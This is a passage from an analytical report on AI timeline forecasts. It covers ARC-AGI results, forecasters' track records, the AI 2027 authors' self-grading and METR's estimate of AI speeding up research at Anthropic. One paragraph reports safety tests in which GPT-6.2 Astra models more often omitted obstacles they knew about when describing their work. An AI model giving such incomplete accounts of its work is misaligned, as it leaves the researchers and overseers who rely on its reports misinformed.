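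Tools mattered more in other results. The Decoder attributed the high scores on the first two ARC tests largely to programs built around the models, though it accepted that the scores had also required real advances in AI. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first mid-year award for ARC-AGI-3 to a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem and plays it by writing and running Python. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote a solver for a maze game and then extended it to handle combat and moving guards.

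These distinctions do not affect when an automated coder would arrive, but they matter to the skeptics' claim about what the network itself can learn. The standard score of 62.7% is better evidence for judging that claim.

### Size, training and practice

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the progress came from larger models, but ARC Prize's results for the AI company Thinking Machines provide some evidence. Its Inkling model scored 36.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. In November, Inkling 2 Mini, presumably a much smaller model, scored 49.3%, so better training must have made up for the smaller size. But Inkling 2 Small, the next model up in the same family, scored 81.7%, so size apparently still helps a great deal when the method stays the same.

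Companies can also scale reinforcement learning by using more computing power for it. Marcus's "pure scaling" excludes this because he meant larger networks and more text. An improvement from reinforcement learning can therefore look like a failure of scaling to Marcus and a success of scaling to someone who counts all the computing power used in training.

A more worrying explanation is that companies train models on problems similar to those in the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous year's contest, said that AI reasoning is still limited by what the training data cover, and warned that this creates new kinds of contamination. A company can benefit without seeing the hidden puzzles by generating a million grid puzzles of its own, checking the answers by computer and training the model on them. Marcus expects this technique to work only in mathematics and coding.

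Some scores fit this explanation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in the version ARC Prize tested in October, scored 78% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 6% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small scored 82% and 3%. A model that was good at unfamiliar problems in general should do reasonably well on both. Part of the difference may come from the harness, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. But every leading model scored near zero when ARC-AGI-3 appeared, and by mid-November models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored more than 97% on it. ARC Prize's summary does not list which harness each of them used.

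If the models got these scores through targeted practice, the scores would be weaker evidence of general intelligence. They would still be evidence against a ceiling on model performance, because they would show that companies can bring a model from failure to near-perfection within months once they can generate problems and grade answers. Companies can do both in programming, so the skeptics' explanation does not undermine AI 2027's first milestone.

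### Whether these systems are still language models

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* separates "base LLMs" such as GPT-4.5, which answer in a single attempt, from "reasoning systems". In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems a new technology on par with the invention of LLMs, but added that AGI would still need new ideas. On this view, the skeptics' target was already out of date when GPT-5 appeared. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, GPT-6 Astra still fits the broader definition of a language model, which allows for the further training that reasoning systems receive.

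Marcus can fairly claim to have been right about pretraining. Companies changed their methods because larger pretrained models were no longer enough, and those models had gained little on the unfamiliar puzzles in the first ARC test. But he used this point to argue that a fast timeline was becoming remote, which follows only if nothing else can replace pretraining for years. Reasoning models had already begun to replace it by the time he wrote. Newport had considered reasoning models and judged them too weak, but the 2026 results contradict him on every test in the table above.

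Skeptics can still claim that language models will never be generally intelligent if they say that Astra is no longer a language model. But that claim would no longer bear on the AI 2027 authors' dates, which already allowed for changes of method.

Marcus has a better defense in the symbolic notes, which he saw as vindication. They contain entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a private shorthand for operating a game's mechanisms. But a neural network invented this notation while playing, without a programmer writing the rules or building a separate module to handle them. If any network that writes formulas counts as neurosymbolic, Marcus's theory is compatible with what the companies were already doing and is no reason to expect delay. The run in which Astra wrote and executed its own solvers is closer to the hybrid he had in mind, but it was easy to build, since the model only needed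 access to a computer.

LeCun's objection holds up better. ARC Prize found that Astra built compact models of how each game worked and used them to plan, which is roughly what LeCun said language models could not do. But the games are simple, with fixed rules and a few colored shapes, so success in them is little evidence about planning in a factory or a kitchen.

### What is still missing

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Astra was more efficient than people in its number of actions, using fewer than the typical human on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, but it was far more expensive. The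 best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried.

The test also doesn't show whether a model can keep learning once people are using it. Astra learned each game quickly by keeping notes, while its weights stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol lost about two-thirds of its score when the software discarded its reasoning, which shows how much this kind of learning depends on keeping a record. Summaries that preserve enough for one game may lose details that matter months later in a long project, and the test can't detect that loss because each game is separate.

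Reports about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, suggest that long tasks are still difficult for it. The model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games. But users complained that on long tasks it stopped to ask odd questions, repeated steps in loops and gave answers that were hard to interpret, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site Wccftech. The model also scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of coding agents. The unchanged coding score is more useful than the complaints, which are second-hand and don't come with any count of how common the problems were. It shows that a model can improve on unfamiliar games without becoming a better programmer.

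In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that in OpenAI's own safety tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they described their work. This is another weakness for research, because a researcher who asks an agent to run an experiment especially needs to hear about those obstacles.

Original research is the largest remaining gap, and the benchmarks barely measure it. FrontierMath supplies questions that are known to have answers, while a researcher has to decide which question is worth months of work and may find that it has no answer. In METR's November tests, models could not design a useful evaluation, which also suggests a gap in research ability. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and self-improving AI, so there is no ARC score for either yet.

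OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. According to HK01's *OpenAI推GPT-6.2 Astra及Sol 效能升成本降 更首達自我改進門檻*, the level means that the model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as an additional, highly capable research engineer for each of them would have in 2024. That is far below AI 2027's superhuman coder, although the level is a minimum and Astra may be well above it. Because the comparison is with an engineer, it is also not evidence that the model can choose experiments.

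## How accurate each side's past forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when a superhuman coder will arrive, but people on every side of the dispute have made shorter-range predictions that have come due. Most of these are about quantities such as test scores and revenue one to three years ahead. They give a fair idea of who has judged the recent pace of AI well, but that skill may not carry over to predicting when AGI will arrive.

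### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered 172 questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Thirty-eight of the questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups put on four AI results that came true:

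| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

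Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so one such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four would be much stronger evidence if they were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models were improving, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake that affected all four forecasts. The experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they also thought an olympiad gold was unlikely.

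Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts of AI scores on MATH and other tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, reports that AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and that the superforecasters, who used the Hypermind platform, missed by the most. In the second year the experts improved, while the superforecasters kept underestimating. The best-calibrated forecasts came from the Metaculus crowd and from Steinhardt himself.

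In late 2025, LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one at the time of the survey, the experts' 14% forecast for 2026 meant about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck probably does not explain the whole difference, since a model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 right only about one time in twenty.

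Forecasters in the tournament also greatly overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. General pessimism about technology therefore cannot fully explain why the forecasters' AI predictions were too low.

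Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. This mildly supports AI 2027, whose forecasts through the end of 2026 mostly extend trends. However, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that never happened, and AI 2027 describes a sharp bend in the trend from 2027 on.

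### Forecasts of 2025

Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked its followers to forecast the year. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected a great deal from AI. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so the AI 2027 team had a hand in the review as well:

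| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
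| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The respondents underestimated Cybench partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected a single model to solve 88% of the problems, when all the models Epoch AI had ever run on the test had together solved only 87%.

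The respondents made their largest errors on revenue and public concern rather than on test results. Revenue was almost twice what they forecast. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculated that even a respondent who started from the right one, about $6.4 billion, and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19 billion. Public concern rose much less than they expected.

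They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models. They put 60% on a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which averages the squared distance between each probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened:

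(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill with much confidence, but they clearly knew more about test scores than about their consequences.

### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project calculated a pace for each measure, so one that took eight months to reach a level the scenario had it reaching in four was given a pace of 50%. Averaging the measures within each category and then taking the mean or median of the categories gave between 58% and 66%.

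A plain average of the 15 predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The authors thought this less informative because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and they were more uncertain about what AI would be able to do with a given amount of it. That is a good reason, and the choice lowered their grade, but 65% is still one of several possible figures spanning almost thirty points.

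The forecasters converted the grade of 0.65 into dates by dividing the scenario's timings by it. In the scenario, the automation of AI research runs through 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
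|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Largest training run | Grows substantially | Probably no larger than GPT-4.5's, though companies disclose little |

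The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version one uses. METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model behind AI 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve displayed at the time, which contained an error. Readers of the scenario in 2025 saw the second curve, so 0.66 is the fairer figure for judging the published forecast. The 1.04 figure is more useful for judging whether the underlying model was sound.

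The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. Companies sold agents that could book a trip, but few people used them, while coding agents caught on quickly. Some of these predictions were easy. The authors said that their description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was one of them, since it was already true when they published it.

### The disputed 17%

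AI software R&D uplift, the measure that matters most to the scenario, did worst. It measures how much AI speeds up improvements to AI software, and in the scenario it reaches 1.9 times by the end of 2026. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts noted that the authors had graded it at 17% and argued that the 65% average obscured this low score by including better results on benchmarks and datacenters.

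Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that most of the shortfall came from the starting point. After they wrote the scenario, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer with AI coding tools than without them. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimate for early 2025 in response. The AI Futures Project told another reader that its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

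A made-up example shows how this can produce a grade of 17%. Suppose AI 2027 estimated that AI made research 20% faster in April 2025 and predicted that it would make it 50% faster a year later, but the real speedup went from 5% to 25%. Measured from the original estimate of 20%, the gain is 5 of the expected 30 points, or 17%. Measured from the corrected 5%, it is 20 of 30, or 67%. The writer at Second Thoughts accepted this explanation and corrected the post. AI 2027 had still overestimated how much AI was helping in the month it was published, and that error made its timeline run early.

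By August the grade had risen. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the rise reflected real events. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and in the spring Lifland thought valuations were about on trend, relying partly on private trading in the companies' shares. Part of it came from a change in method, because the update dropped old predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 that had gone badly. The authors didn't publish a figure for how much the grade would have risen under the old method.

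The AI Futures Project also listed new misses. In the story, China brings its AI companies together in a national project in mid-2026, but the group thought it would have heard if that had happened. American companies were also less secure than the story predicted. The worst error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI. The AI Digest's respondents had made the same mistake, which suggests that people who follow AI closely overestimate how much everyone else does.

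### The November reversal

In November the speed-up from AI went from the weakest grade to one of the strongest. Along with its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the story. (The 1.7 covers all progress. The story's 1.9 for the end of 2026 covers only software, and with growth in computing power unchanged it comes to about 1.45 overall.)

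METR said it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of about 1.2, roughly the scenario's figure for early 2026. The estimate is therefore consistent with the real world being well behind the scenario or ahead of it.

Outsiders also cannot check it, because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers worked at the company for 11 weeks, but a skeptic of the intelligence explosion said their report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and finished third in the AI Digest survey, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

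If METR is right, people who took short timelines seriously also underestimated the speed-up. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* describes each of the following five years. Alexander thought it basically reasonable but listed its mistakes in Astral Codex Ten, including two about timing. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been, as he has since acknowledged.

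Kokotajlo was too slow on two points and too alarmed on the third. But Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge, and the essay gave no probabilities, so nobody can score it the way the Forecasting Research Institute scores its tournaments. People also remember the essay because it turned out well, and some of the many scenarios written in 2021 would have looked good by chance. The essay stops before an intelligence explosion, so it is better evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading than that he can predict when such an explosion will happen.

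### Marcus and the enthusiasts

Marcus rarely attaches both a number and a deadline to his claims, which makes his record hard to score. He gave both for a list of tasks that he and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about AI in 2027. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025, though he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions*, one blogger's annual review of such forecasts, judged him correct because AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the tasks.

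The doubts about agents in his essay on AI 2027 also held up for that year. In grading its own forecasts, the AI 2027 team described agents as unreliable in practice and said AI helped a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research.

These successes are weak evidence about who is right on timelines, because a correct forecast favors one side only to the extent that the other side thought it less likely. AI 2027 also describes unreliable agents in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that Marcus was 95% sure of his prediction about the tasks and Kokotajlo would have given it 85%. Its success would then raise the odds of Marcus's view against Kokotajlo's by only about 12%. Marcus's remark in August 2025 that AGI in 2027 was growing more remote by the day would have been a better test between them, but he gave no probability that anyone could check.

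The review gives stronger support to his argument about broken promises. Of its 12 resolved predictions about 2025, nine overestimated what AI would do. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which the reviewer judged false in any relevant sense. Another forecaster had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The reviewer warned that people with dramatic expectations are more likely to announce them, so the sample is skewed towards overestimates. The AI 2027 forecasts were more careful than most of these, and their grade of 65% is a much smaller miss.

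### From short-range errors to AGI dates

It is tempting to conclude that superforecasters, having underestimated AI's progress on tests, must also be too late with their AGI date. How much their earlier errors matter depends on what they misjudged. In spring 2026 LEAP's median expert expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030 and to reach AGI in 2050. Suppose AI manages the tasks in spring 2027, one year after the survey instead of about four and a half. Two corrections are then possible:

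| What the experts got wrong | Corrected AGI date |
|---|---|
| Only the date of the eight-hour tasks | About 2047 |
| The speed of everything, by the same factor | About 2031 |

The first correction suits benchmark skeptics such as Erdil, whose AGI date would barely change even if he misjudged every test score. His co-author Matthew Barnett predicted in 2025 that AI 2027 would look roughly correct until around 2029. But he did not expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then, or labor force participation to halve. For Barnett, the scenario's accuracy so far is no reason to believe its ending.

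The blog Second Thoughts similarly argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something slower will predict much the same things until strong AGI arrives. Lifland thought this went too far. He expects plenty of evidence before then, but worries that it will be hard to interpret and so won't change people's minds.

The limited data available show no link between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-range views. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others and were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Neither result is a direct test, since the tournament estimates concern risks instead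 of dates and the survey covers a single year.

Forecasters who dismiss benchmarks should at least be able to predict AI's effects in the real world, but the record on this is mixed. Revenue is a measure of usefulness, and even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey underestimated it by almost half. But customers pay for AI that helps their staff as well as AI that replaces them. Second Thoughts put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion in the spring of 2026, and called this extraordinary for such a young technology but very low for machines as capable as their test scores implied.

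The records of AI's work inside OpenAI and Google fit the second half of that judgment. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* contrasts those records with the benchmark forecasts but still calls the forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many cases. AI 2027 predicted test scores fairly accurately by extending past trends. But its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, the figure its 2027 timeline depends on most, was too high when it was published.

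## How the authors revised their dates, and why

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their estimate of how much AI speeds up research twice, and each time their own dates moved a long way. They lowered it during 2025 and forecast later dates, then raised it sharply in November 2026 and forecast earlier ones. Their medians for each milestone were:

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
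| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Automated coder | December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2026 | – | About 2033 |

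In November the authors gave no single date for top-expert-dominating AI. Their chances of its arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

### Later dates in 2025

The first two rows of the table concern different events, so comparing them understates the delay. AGI in Kokotajlo's sense includes coding, so it can't arrive before the automated coder. If he expected the coder in late 2029, his AGI median must have moved back from 2028 by at least about a year. Lifland had given 2030 for the superhuman coder, and by January 2026 he gave early 2032 for the automated coder, probably an easier milestone.

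The authors moved their dates back partly because METR's randomized trial led them to lower their estimate of how much AI was helping. The rest of the delay came from the smaller early speed-up in the December 2025 model. Marcus had doubted that agents would do much for AI research in 2025, and the authors came to a similar view of that year. However, they changed their minds because of a measurement, and they did not accept his claim that language models lack something essential.

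Several newspapers exaggerated the delay by measuring it from the year in the title. The authors added their explanatory note to *AI 2027* on November 22, 2025, and the AI Futures Project published its clarification, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings", on January 27, 2026. Marcus could still fairly say that the dates had moved closer to his view.

### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

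On April 2, 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because of new data. METR had revised its time-horizon test, and the group added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his from five and a half to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

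By a simple extrapolation, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time mattered more than his lower horizon requirement. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was 70 minutes, and three working years are about 6,000 hours, so reaching a three-year horizon takes a little over 12 doublings. Cutting the doubling time to four months saves about 18 months, and lowering the requirement to one year saves only about six more. The lower requirement is also easier to dispute, since the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was barely longer than that of GPT-5.2.

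The group also found support outside METR's data. Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and some researchers at AI companies kept predicting automated research sooner than the group did. The group gave these predictions little weight, but noted that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

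The August revision changed the method and came closer than any other to acting on critics' objections. Until then, the group had used time horizons to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They also acknowledged strong disagreement about whether the time-horizon trend will bend upwards, a question critics had argued about since 2025.

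Their preferred replacement extends the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies. If engineers code *U* times as fast with AI, the part that AI adds is *U* − 1, and the method assumes that this part doubles at a steady rate. The wait for an automated coder is then

d × log₂((U at automated coder − 1) / (U today − 1)),

where *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo put today's speed-up at 2, the final one at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

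The answer depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only that one:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis for the figure | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

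METR thought its own figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo thought Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their speed-up, but he argued that a constant exaggeration would not explain why the figure they reported had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

The group expects the speed-up to grow somewhat faster than this simple method assumes, and Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier, in November 2027. Extrapolating the companies' revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. They disagreed more about how long an automated coder could take if progress stalls than about how soon one could arrive.

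### What METR measured at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models, test scores for unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and internal surveys.

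METR's main measurement compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. METR found that their scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since then as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The newest points on the graph are unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included the unreleased models.

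METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

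Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains, estimating on average in informal polls on the company's chat system that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

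### Doubts about METR's estimate

Outsiders can't check the most important step, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public can see the benchmark graph but has to take the 80% largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

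METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves.

The 1.9 figure depends on choices in the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

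The index also covers only well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. FutureSearch expects the delays to come from vaguer work. METR also saw possible errors in the other direction. For example, more automation could speed up progress further.

Another doubt is that the graph might show one large jump and no lasting change of pace, since Anthropic's Mythos models did much better than their predecessors. Suppose, hypothetically, that the index normally rises 15 points a year and a single new model adds 10 more. That year's 25-point rise would look like a pace 1.7 times normal, but the index would rise by 15 points again the next year.

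dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to test this idea and found that the scores fit a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's evidence rules out a jump alone, in dprkay's view. thezvi agrees, because the unreleased models kept improving at the faster pace. A jump would still matter to a forecast, since anyone who extends the line into 2027 should extend only the steeper slope.

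METR studied a single company, so its report is limited evidence about the industry. That limitation matters less for predicting when the first superhuman AI researcher will arrive, because one company is enough to build it.

### From METR's report to 2027

Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's main result and adding it to 1 gives about 1.7, the speed-up due to AI that Lifland and colleagues drew from the report. Repeating that sum for METR's other results shows how uncertain it is:

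| Basis | Total speed-up | Part due to AI, if 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's figure at the release of Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| METR's main result | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest of METR's analyses | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The last three rows are above the scenario's 1.45 for the end of 2026, which implies that reality is ahead of the scenario. From the main result, the authors calculate a lead of five months. The first two rows imply that reality is behind.

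If about half of progress comes from growth in computing power, which AI has not sped up, software research must go about 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast. Staff would have to work faster still, because they also wait for experiments to finish.

The result surprised the authors. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. They responded with several new forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher:

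| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
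| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods are not independent. All but Davidson's rely on data from Anthropic, and several start from METR's estimate. The method based on staff reports gives the latest date, although Lifland and colleagues suspect those reports are too optimistic. Davidson's model relies on the disputed assumption that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone.

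The February 2027 date is the least convincing. To get it, the authors ran their old model many times with different inputs and threw out every run that didn't reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November. In Kokotajlo's version, that leaves fewer than one run in 25, and these runs need unusual inputs. In the typical surviving run, by September 2026 AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher, which is hard to reconcile with AI models' poor results in METR's November tests of judgment. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

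How far the report should move a forecaster depends on how much they trusted the old model. As an illustration, suppose someone accepted the 4%, and that METR would report a figure like this 80% of the time if the speed-up really were that large and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the speed-up is real is then

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

The authors went further and concluded that the model was wrong. They had some grounds for this, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before METR's report, according to thezvi. But that estimate came from the same company, so it isn't fully separate evidence.

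Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that their modeling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. They also analyzed why their old model had failed, but called the analysis "highly preliminary" and came to no strong conclusion. A forecaster who doesn't know why a model missed a jump in the speed-up has little basis for predicting how long the faster pace will last.

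### Responses to the November update

thezvi, who had expected short timelines for some time, thought the authors had moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence that year as the default. Even so, thezvi would be surprised to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

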